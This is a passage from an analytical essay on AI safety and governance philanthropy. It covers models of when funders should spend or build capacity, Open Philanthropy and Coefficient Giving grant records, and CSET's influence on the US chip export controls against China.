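Building capacity comes out ahead in both columns, but in the second its lead over campaigning now is small. There, campaigning now becomes the better choice if the chance of a later opportunity falls from 0.8 to below about 0.71. In general, building beats campaigning now if the chance of a later opportunity is more than 1/(1 + 2r), where r is the chance that research gives an answer. When the chance of a later opportunity is 0.8, building is better if r is above 12.5%. Waiting unprepared, with the money kept and nobody trained, beats campaigning now only if r is above about 44%, so a funder who chooses it has to be much more optimistic about research.

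These results depend heavily on the penalty for being unprepared. If a latecomer could get 90% of the effect by hiring good people at short notice, waiting would be worth 43.2 in the first column, slightly more than building.

They also depend on the funder's willingness to act in the end. If the funder refuses to campaign unless research has settled the matter, and the chance of an answer is one in five, building is worth only 0.8 × 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 4.6, while waiting unprepared is worth 4.8. Trained people are of little use to a funder that will never ask them to do anything contested. Muehlhauser did not say when his team would ask for such work, so it is hard to tell how much of the value in the table its field-building could have captured.

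Such a refusal would be right if the possible harm were larger. With a potential loss of 200 units instead of 100, the first estimate becomes 60 − 80 = −20, so a sensible funder acts only when it knows that the goal is good. Campaigning now would be worth −25. If research is certain to succeed, building is worth 43 and waiting 24. If research has only a one-in-five chance, building is worth 4.6 and waiting 4.8, so it hardly matters whether the funder trains anyone.

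### When capacity does harm

The calculation so far assumes that the organisation itself does no harm, which is too generous. Its staff might leave for companies that are racing to build AI, or its publicity might persuade a government to join the race. Suppose that creating the organisation carries some chance of doing 100 units of harm. If research is certain to give an answer, building still beats waiting unprepared as long as that chance is below 19%. If research has only a one-in-five chance of giving an answer, the limit falls to about 6%. The added risk does not affect the choice between building and campaigning immediately, because both require the organisation.

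Organisations can also be hard to redirect. People who have spent five years preparing a licensing law may keep campaigning for it after research has shown it to be harmful, perhaps with another donor's money. If they always did so, the value of building in the first column would fall from 43 to 11, because the research would no longer affect what happened. Building becomes worse than waiting unprepared, which is worth 24, once the chance that they ignore unfavourable research exceeds about 59%. A funder can reduce this danger by paying for general expertise, or for several groups that disagree, instead of an organisation founded to promote one law.

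### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much larger model of the same choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In the model, one funder controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for AI risk. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge and skilled safety researchers. Influence is how much control the funder has over AI development, whether through personal contacts or by getting policies passed.

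Research and influence both accumulate, but with sharply diminishing returns. On Cook and Corlouer's main guesses, influence grows each year by x^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25I, where x is that year's spending, I is the influence already gained and c is a factor that shrinks as more groups compete for influence. Doubling the spending therefore adds only about 15% to the gain before decay, and without new spending half of the influence disappears in just under three years. Research grows by x^0.3 and fades by about 3% a year.

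The funder's preparedness is a weighted mix of the two, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with it along an S-shaped curve. A little more preparedness raises that chance a lot in the middle of the curve, but very little near the bottom or top. For every future year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well, discounts the result by 2% a year for other catastrophes, and adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest total, though it does not always find it.

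Cook and Corlouer ran nine versions, with three levels of difficulty and three dates by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year, were roughly these:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
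| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The figures in their text vary by a few percentage points for the hard cases. They estimated that the actual spending rate was at most 3%, so every version favoured faster spending. The loss from slower spending varied widely. Compared with a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the model's total by 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 arrival, but by less than 2% with high difficulty and a 2050 arrival.

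A higher discount rate or more gently diminishing returns also led to faster spending. With a tenth of the money, the funder did better to save until it could afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve. Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a warning period before AGI in which the funder can spend some of its savings quickly. In the main model this raised the best spending rate, though one might expect it to favour saving. In a later appendix, Cook suggested that leaving the alarm out would raise the rate, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

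That appendix, added in November 2022, used a range of values for nearly every input instead of a single guess, to find a spending rule that did well across the whole range. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before and 6% after. Cook called these results preliminary because they used few samples. The best rates were still above 3%, but far below the 35% at the top of the original range.

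Other models have reached similar or lower figures. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is likely to come soon, though its author says the model is wrong. Cook and Corlouer also built an alternative model, in which the funder accumulates skills, trust and other things that grow, then uses them up on direct work. With AGI expected in 2040 or 2050, the best plan used up no more than about 3% a year at first and left most of the effort until around the expected date. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum found it odd that the greatest effort came after the most likely arrival date, and wondered whether this counted against the model.

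### Inputs nobody has measured

The main model has about 40 inputs. A few come from records, such as past grants, stock-market returns and the fortunes of the main donors, but even these could change fast. Cook and Corlouer estimated the movement's wealth and its growth from a total of $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's fortune, and FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. They had also tried a much lower growth rate of 5% a year. This reduced the best spending rate, but it was still higher than the actual one, so the collapse weakens their conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

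Cook guessed most of the rest, after spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Nobody has measured how quickly influence over AI companies fades, how far influence can substitute for research, how fast returns diminish, or how much a given amount of preparedness improves the odds. The last matters a great deal. In the model, the discounted chance of success is about 3% if the funder has a thousandth of its money, 32% with all of it and 67% with ten times as much. If spending changed the odds that much, philanthropy would be one of the main influences on how AGI turns out, which is hard to reconcile with the very slight effects Muehlhauser presumed.

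Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it included no research by outsiders, especially if AGI is far off. They also assumed constant returns to spending over time, but acknowledged that real funders were short of good projects and of people to vet them. If those shortages were easing, the funder had more reason to save.

For the dispute over strategic clarity, however, the model's most important omission is the possibility that spending does harm. More influence never lowers the chance of success, as if a funder with control over AI development would always know what to do with it. The funder's spending also cannot make AGI arrive sooner, although Cook and Corlouer mention that it might in reality. Their result is therefore a reason to have spent faster on work that was very unlikely to backfire, such as some kinds of research and training, but it doesn't show whether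 to campaign for a law that might make matters worse.

The small example above includes harm, but its inputs are just as unmeasured. Nobody recorded in 2018 how likely research was to reveal which goals were good, how likely a later opportunity was to arise, or how badly an unprepared funder would handle it. Surveys of specialists provide some evidence of whether strategic clarity was improving, and the histories of particular grants show how long new organisations took to become useful.

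## What the grant records show

If doubt about goals held funders back, we would expect them to have spent little on AI governance, and to have spent most of it on research and training rather than campaigns for particular laws. Open Philanthropy's grants fit the prediction about research and training better than the one about total spending. It made many small governance grants and a few very large ones, so its yearly totals vary widely and can look cautious or bold depending on how one counts a single grant.

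### Thirty-seven grants, 2015 to 2020

In a footnote to his 2020 post, Muehlhauser listed every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance. Many recipients also did other work. OpenAI, for example, worked on technical safety, and the charity 80,000 Hours gave career advice on many subjects. So he guessed what share of each grant supported governance and sorted the grants into three bands.

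| Year | Over 90% governance | 35% to 90% | Under 35% | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

Open Philanthropy made only eight grants mainly for governance in its first five years of work on AI, then 14 in 2020. Muehlhauser publicly explained that year how unsure his team was about its goals, so the doubt did not stop Open Philanthropy from making more grants.

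Caution may have affected who received the grants. Half of the 14 grants went to think tanks, university centres and consultancies that work on security, such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security. The others included scholarships, training at the Wilson Center and research at GovAI. None of the recipients was a group set up to campaign for an AI law.

Muehlhauser's list has no amounts, so counting its grants gives equal weight to grants of very different sizes. AI Impacts, a small research group, got $100,000 over two years in 2018, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that copies funders' grant records. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and national security.

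Muehlhauser's bands at least give a range for governance spending. He put the $30 million grant to OpenAI in the middle band, so between $10.5 million and $27 million of it supported governance. Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $40 million for AI risk in 2017, which leaves about $10 million for everything else. Its governance spending that year was therefore between $10 million and $37 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much of the OpenAI grant supported governance.

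The bands matter much less for 2019, because CSET's grant was in the top band, so at least $49.5 million of it counts as governance funding. The only other grant on the list that year went to 80,000 Hours, and less than 35% of it was for governance. The CSET grant was one of the largest in Open Philanthropy's history, but the funder awarded almost nothing else for AI governance that year. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that the two largest grants Open Philanthropy had made by early 2024 totaled $129 million and went to global health charities.

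Awarding $55 million at once was bold, but the funder could still have had deep doubts about which policies were good, because a think tank can study many policies without promoting any of them.

### The 2022 grants

By 2022 Open Philanthropy was making more multimillion-dollar governance grants. Its public list has 47 AI grants dated that year, worth about $72 million. Nine of them were plainly for governance and totaled $24.4 million.

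| Recipient | Amount in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), research on AI trends and their effects | $13.3 million |
| Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank | $4.8 million |
| Rethink Priorities, a research organisation | $2.7 million |
| Wilson Center, training for policymakers | $2.0 million |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $0.6 million |
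| Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank | $0.4 million |
| Georgetown University, a policy fellowship | $0.2 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, work on AI standards | $0.2 million |
| GovAI, a workshop on computing power | $0.05 million |

The MIT grant, which paid for research on where the technology was going, makes up more than half of the total. It belongs in the table because Muehlhauser had put an earlier MIT grant in his top band, but defining governance as work on laws and institutions would reduce the total to $11 million. Including three more grants for research on AI trends would instead raise the total to almost $27 million.

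Most of the remaining $45 million or so went to technical safety research and to training people for it, so technical work received nearly twice as much as governance. Two things could explain the gap. Muehlhauser had found that doubt about whether an action would help or harm was less common in technical work, and Dewey had described a shortage of AI strategy specialists in 2017.

Both sums were small for a funder of this size. Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million to all causes in 2023, according to Berger, and its 2022 governance grants equal less than 4% of that. In August 2022 it also gave $8.9 million for a coworking space for effective altruists in Harvard Square, more than any governance grant that year except MIT's. A general reluctance to spend on speculative projects was therefore not what limited its governance funding.

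Whether governance spending rose or fell between 2019 and 2022 depends on how one counts CSET's founding grant:

| Governance total | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding grant counted when awarded | $10–37 million | $50 million or more | $24–27 million |
| Founding grant spread over five years | $10–37 million | about $10 million or more | $34–38 million |
| Founding grant left out | $10–37 million | part of one grant | $24–27 million |

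Governance spending halved if grants are counted by date of award, but grew several times over by either of the other two methods. The first method is a better measure of the funder's willingness to commit money, and the second of how much work was going on.

Earlier attempts to find a trend ran into the same difficulty. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022) fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for all AI work and found growth of about $9 million a year, but the line explained only 40% of the variation. OpenAI and CSET alone received $85 million, about a quarter of the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had granted to the whole field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff.

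### More money per grantmaker

Grants across the global catastrophic risks portfolio, which includes AI, biosecurity and the training of new people, rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Berger reported this as a criticism of his own organisation, because the number of programme staff had only doubled, so the amount of grant money per staff member was at least three and a half times what it had been.

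Berger presumably left CSET's $55 million out of the 2019 total behind his sevenfold figure, or spread it over several years, though he does not explain his method. If that total had included all $55 million, the 2022 total would have had to exceed $385 million. Open Philanthropy's listed grants for AI and for building the longtermist community came to about $145 million in 2022, and biosecurity grants are unlikely to have made up the other $240 million.

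He also estimated that the set of projects worth funding had grown by about 50% a year over the past few years. At that rate, by 2022 it would have been about 3.4 times its 2019 size, while grants grew twice as much. If both figures are right, Open Philanthropy funded a smaller share of the available projects in 2019 than in 2022, or it became less selective in between.

Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy had become less selective. It helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, while FTX was promising huge sums to the same community. Berger wrote that this apparent abundance had lowered the funding bar, and that the purchase would not have met the later, higher bar. Open Philanthropy could evidently accept weaker projects when money seemed plentiful, without having learned anything new about AI policy.

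### Other funders' money

The smaller funders could not have made up for Open Philanthropy's hesitation. The Long-Term Future Fund's spending on all subjects in 2020 was about a fortieth of the CSET grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its late-2021 round, which also funded work outside AI, to total less than a quarter of that grant.

Only the FTX Future Fund had money on a similar scale. It had awarded $160 million by September 2022, but that total included grants to other causes, so it is only a very loose upper limit on the fund's AI governance grants. The fund collapsed after about nine months, so even if a large share of the money went to AI governance, its grants would be weak evidence of how it would have behaved over several years.

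Adding the funders' totals together can also count the same dollar twice. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $7.8 million to EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, to pass on as grants. A total for the field should count that money only once, either when Open Philanthropy gave it or when EA Funds did.

By 2024 there were more donors, though most were still small. *Open Philanthropy's Request for proposals*, its call for governance projects that year, mentioned more than twenty other philanthropists who had asked to hear about promising grants. Open Philanthropy expected them to give a total of over $50 million in 2024, and estimated that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from AI was probably less than $200 million a year. Philanthropists gave about $10 billion to limit climate change in 2022, probably at least fifty times as much.

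*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a survey of the field's donors, still described Coefficient Giving as by far the largest. It listed the Long-Term Future Fund at $3 million and Manifund, an online platform for funding projects, at $6 million.

### The shocks of 2022

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. By March 2024, Berger wrote, they had recovered to about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. The organisation doubled the benefit per dollar it required from grants in global health and its other nearer-term causes.

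FTX's collapse in November then removed the other large funder of work on catastrophic risks, the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars, and its loss cut the expected future funding for this work by more than half.

The loss of a big donor made Open Philanthropy's own grants look more valuable. Open Philanthropy assumes that returns to spending are roughly logarithmic, so if a field receives F dollars, the good done is proportional to ln F and one more dollar adds an amount proportional to 1/F. When F halves, the next dollar does twice as much good, because the remaining donor can fund the best projects that lost their funding.

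The two shocks therefore pulled in opposite directions. Open Philanthropy paused new catastrophic risk commitments, raised its funding bar there too, and began reviewing internally how to divide its money between causes. It lifted the pause in early 2023. The review kept the higher bar but recommended roughly doubling spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if enough projects could meet it. One reason was that these projects varied more in expected value than those in global health, where many grants were close to the bar, so raising it ruled out fewer of the best catastrophic risk projects.

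The public list still has 16 AI grants dated November or December 2022, totaling about $12 million. Presumably staff had agreed to many of them before the pause. Only one was plainly for governance, the $239,000 policy fellowship at Georgetown.

Changes in share prices and a fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange affected how much money there was and who had it, but gave no one a reason to think that regulation would do more good or more harm. Grantmaking slowed around the end of 2022 because of these events, not because a funder was waiting for strategic clarity.

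### The growth after 2023

The pause ended just as governments were becoming interested in AI risk. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its governance grants after ChatGPT's release. Berger, however, reported that total grants for catastrophic risks had not increased much in 2023 and that the year's expansion was mostly hiring. Both accounts can be right if governance received a larger share of a fairly flat total.

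The governance team issued its first open call for proposals in 2024. It invited applications in six areas:

- technical tools for governance, such as tests of what AI models can do
- detailed proposals for government policy
- safety practices for leading AI companies
- international agreements
- law
- analysis of how AI might develop and cause harm

New recipients could usually expect $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. By October the team had so many applications that it raised its standard for pursuing them. It said in a notice that the applications were strong and it lacked the staff to assess them. It expected to turn away some it would have pursued a few months earlier.

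The call also asked for research that would improve the field's "strategic clarity", so Open Philanthropy was inviting detailed policy proposals while still paying people to find out which ones were worth having. Applicants had to name the main ways their projects could do harm, which made the old worry about backfiring one criterion among several.

Some of the larger grants left the choice of goals to the recipient, so the funder did not have to decide which laws it wanted. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million to be spent at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who assigned it to RAND's centre for technology and security policy. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $5.4 million over four years for a programme in technical AI governance at Oxford.

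Spending on technical safety is easier to follow. It rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That was about half again as much as the $105 million that the straight line fitted in 2022 had projected for all AI work in 2025. The letter has no matching total for governance. The team closed the governance call on 25 January 2026 so that staff could look for gaps in the field themselves. In a notice preserved by Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the team said it expected its giving to keep growing that year.

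Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's figure. Its plans for AI then grew very quickly. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because building new organisations takes a lot of staff time. By about May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by its staff, put expected AI grants from Good Ventures at around $1 billion in 2026 alone.

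The $1 billion was a planned sum that covered technical work as well as governance, and it may include a wider range of projects than earlier figures. In October 2025 the funder renamed its programme from Potential Risks from Advanced AI to Navigating Transformative AI because, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), it wanted to remain open to projects that would help people benefit from the technology. Even so, the sum is about fourteen times the total of Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2022.

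Newer donors may add much more. The recruitment post describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, partly as investments. Much of the new money in philanthropy is likely to come from AI companies' staff and shareholders. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* asked Berger what American philanthropy would look like if Anthropic and OpenAI went public that year.

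Strategic clarity does not explain this growth well. According to the March letter, Coefficient Giving still had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was funding a range of work that seemed useful in many possible futures. Muehlhauser's team had followed much the same policy in 2020. By 2026 the funder had far more money, more applicants and a stronger belief that powerful AI was close.

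### Refused grants and missing applicants

Grant records leave out projects that funders turned down and projects that nobody proposed. A small total for 2018 could mean either that Open Philanthropy rejected good governance work because it doubted the goals, or that hardly anybody asked for money. The team did not hold an open call until 2024, so there is no count of earlier applicants to distinguish these explanations. The many good proposals in 2024 do not show which is right, because public interest in AI had grown by then and earlier grants had trained some of the applicants.

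Even the record of grants made has become less complete. Open Philanthropy's database generally leaves out money that other donors give on its advice (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, so extending the yearly totals from the database will understate recent growth.

A promising organisation's lack of money does not prove that funders doubt its goals. In the comments on the 2026 recruitment post, someone who had sometimes assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five AI safety organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving did not give them more if grantmakers were so scarce.

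A member of its staff gave several possible reasons. An organisation might want to depend less on one donor. It might be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet the bar. It might have found room to expand soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its application. None of these reasons involves doubt about whether the work would help or harm, yet they all look the same in a table of grants.

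Funders also affect the supply of good projects. Staff at Coefficient Giving now look for a gap in the field, find a founder and help set up an organisation to fill it. This is far slower per dollar than answering applications, according to the recruitment post, but the CEO's letter says many of the funder's best grants came about this way. A lack of good governance projects in 2018 was therefore partly due to how few people Open Philanthropy had to create them.

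## A large early bet: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Open Philanthropy made its largest AI governance grant of these years in January 2019, when it committed $55 million to CSET without waiting to learn which policies were good. Muehlhauser, who later explained the funder's caution, investigated this grant, which was the clearest exception to that caution.

Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in January 2021. That August, a month after Muehlhauser publicly called the lack of strategic clarity a bottleneck, it recommended $38.9 million more over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total $101.9 million. CSET announced a $42 million increase and a total of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The increase seems to be mostly money from these grants, so adding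 it to them would count most of it twice.

CSET had other donors, but they gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024, less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy's grants provided in an average year.

### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected that if AI kept advancing quickly, people would increasingly demand government action. Large funding decisions or new rules could then do great good or great harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Whichever policies proved right, officials would need people who understood both the technology and the government's options.

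The funder did want CSET's advisers to have a particular outlook, though. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that national security officials focus too much on being technologically ahead. A country with the best AI can still suffer an accident with it, or end up in an arms race or a crisis where each side is tempted to strike first. Open Philanthropy thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these dangers much worse, and it hoped that better-informed officials would take them seriously.

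The rest of the case depended on Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. He had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked in global health and co-founded the charity New Harvest. Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and it checked his reputation by talking privately with defence and intelligence leaders.

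Matheny had recruited a former CIA specialist in Chinese technology; a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces; Ben Buchanan, who studied cybersecurity and foreign policy; and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. The funder called the grant an excellent bet under its hits-based approach, and the best chance it expected to have for some time to improve the advice officials received.

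### Open Philanthropy's reservations

Open Philanthropy admitted that the grant might be premature. Advanced AI was still speculative and poorly understood, so CSET might have nothing useful to say.

Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might do harm by succeeding. If a prominent think tank drew attention to AI as a security issue, governments might regulate too early, as Karnofsky had feared in 2016. Open Philanthropy judged that the people at CSET shared its caution and could communicate carefully, but it would have little control over what they recommended or what officials did with their advice.

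The third reservation was about leadership. Open Philanthropy said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House about two years after the launch, and Dewey Murdick, CSET's head of data science, replaced him. The August 2021 grant suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the change.

### From launch to influence

By the time the extra money was announced in 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. The White House, the National Security Commission and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its research. Former staff worked in Congress, at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president.

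The work on chips gives the best view of CSET's lead time.

| Date | Event | Time since the grant |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Matheny urges the House Budget Committee to support multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment | 1 year 8 months |
| Early 2021 | Matheny and several of CSET's researchers join the Biden administration | About 2 years |
| Summer 2021 | Senior officials approve an internal NSC strategy paper on technology | About 2½ years |
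| Late 2021 | A first plan for export controls is ready | Almost 3 years |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department issues the controls | 3 years 9 months |

This was fast for a new institution, partly because many of its people were already experienced. Tarun Chhabra, who became the NSC's senior director for technology, had served on the NSC staff from 2015 to 2017 and then worked at the Brookings Institution before joining CSET in 2019, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. A think tank that had to train recent graduates would presumably take much longer to place anyone in such a job.

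The timing of the grant also mattered. By early 2021, when a new administration was filling its posts, CSET had given its researchers two years to work on AI and publish proposals. If Open Philanthropy had waited until then to fund the center, the same people might still have entered government, but with less preparation.

Several of them later took other influential jobs. Matheny went on to lead RAND. Buchanan served as White House special adviser on AI and is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to AbeBooks' short biography, *Ben Buchanan*. Chhabra became head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would prepare people for government, but some of the expertise it paid for is now used by a company that builds AI.

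### CSET and the chip controls

Developers train large AI models on many specialised chips. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful ones and of equipment for making advanced chips. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The controls also used the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States restrict goods made abroad if their production relies on American technology. A Taiwanese factory could therefore need an American licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer.

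CSET researchers Buchanan, Chhabra and Saif Khan had written reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. All three joined the administration. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls, and Khan helped design them. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. The two overlapped, since Matheny had belonged to both.

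CSET's research also bore on a dispute inside the government, which *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis, 2026) describes. Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever the United States did, and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology so that Washington would have leverage in later negotiations. Research by CSET and the commission suggested that catching up would be very hard, mainly because China lacked the expertise to build the necessary equipment. If so, cutting off both chips and equipment would set China back seriously. Biden sided with the officials who wanted controls.

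It is much harder to show that the controls would not have happened without CSET. The first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019, found that companies could avoid the rules by shipping from other countries, and turned to the foreign direct product rule in 2020. It also pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Biden's appointees had instructions to work on equipment controls before he took office, according to The Wire China, and the Pentagon and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported such controls. So some tightening was likely anyway. CSET's researchers probably had more influence on how soon the rules came and how well they targeted the weak points in China's supply chain.

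The administration also went further than the commission, which had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022, Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Chivvis explains that officials expected China to match advanced chips soon by combining many older ones. Seeking the largest possible lead was close to the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would make officials question.

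### How much the controls slowed China

A funder worried about AI catastrophes would count the controls as a success if they slowed Chinese AI and if a larger American lead made disaster less likely, but as a harm if they made the two countries race harder or cooperate less on safety.

The controls did make advanced chips scarcer in China. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than it needed. In August, Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the NSC under Trump and Biden, said China was still not self-reliant in these chips.

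But the rules also had gaps from the start. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold modified versions of its chips to China until the Commerce Department banned those too in October 2023. The Wire China reported that Nvidia's Chinese revenue almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026), an interview with one of CSET's researchers, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough by early 2026 standards for one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres until the Commerce Department restricted this in November 2026 (see Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*).

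*Hard Then, Harder Now (2025)* finds similar weaknesses in CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's restrictions grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The chip controls grew similarly, with major additions in 2023, 2024 and early 2025. Wessner similarly argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

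### The objection from another grantee

Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose vice president, Paul Scharre, opposed the controls. Berger cited this in 2024 as evidence that the funder's grantees disagreed with one another.

In *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*, Scharre (2023) accepted that the controls would probably limit Chinese companies' ability to train the most advanced models. But he objected that they would speed up China's effort to make its own chips, because they gave foreign suppliers a reason to remove American technology from their products and Chinese data centres a reason to buy from domestic companies they could rely on. He favoured continuing to sell to ordinary Chinese businesses while refusing sales for military use or human rights abuses. Washington could then have threatened to cut off supplies later,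 as it had done to Huawei.

Some of this has not happened as he feared. In November 2022, Scharre warned that companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could replace American components if they had enough reason to (CNAS, 2022). Instead, the Netherlands and Japan agreed within four months to impose their own controls, though reluctantly and with weaker rules than Washington wanted. Biden's officials also answered the argument about dependence, saying that China was already trying to replace American technology, so continued sales would help its armed forces without keeping it dependent for long.

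His main prediction is harder to check. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a newsletter article hostile to the controls. That growth fits Scharre's argument, but the Chinese programme might also have expanded without the controls.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how the two approaches might turn out. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. Under the looser policy, American cloud companies rent computing power to Chinese customers. Under the stricter one, the US government acts against smuggling and unregulated renting, and withdraws licences to sell the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips, to China.

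| US policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given rate of Chinese progress, strict controls leave a larger gap. But Scharre argues that the policy affects the rate. If strict controls led China to expand production quickly and looser ones kept it slow, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy, but China would still depend on American chips under the looser one. The strict policy would give the United States a larger lead in 2027, so anyone who expects the most dangerous period of AI development within a year or two has more reason to favour it.

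### Safety and rivalry

A lead reduces the risk of catastrophe only if someone uses it for that purpose. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favour strict controls now make this argument directly. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors, perhaps soon without human help. If that is dangerous, they argue, American developers should slow down, but they can reasonably do so only if China slows down too. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in strict controls, just as Nvidia has one in selling more chips.

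Buchanan's later assessment was modest. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025, he discussed how a lead in computing power gives the United States time but not safety. The value of the controls depends on how companies and governments use that time, which neither CSET nor its funder could decide.

The diplomatic damage is easier to see. China responded by restricting minerals that American industry needs, and the two countries went on retaliating against each other. Chivvis lists the controls, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as three disputes that deepened the crisis between them in 2022. China had already cut off military contacts and climate talks in August, after Pelosi's visit, so the controls, which came two months later, did not start the crisis. The danger of a complete breakdown also made the White House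 keener on a summit. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali on 14 November 2022, five weeks after the controls, and set up a senior channel for talks that later helped to steady the relationship.

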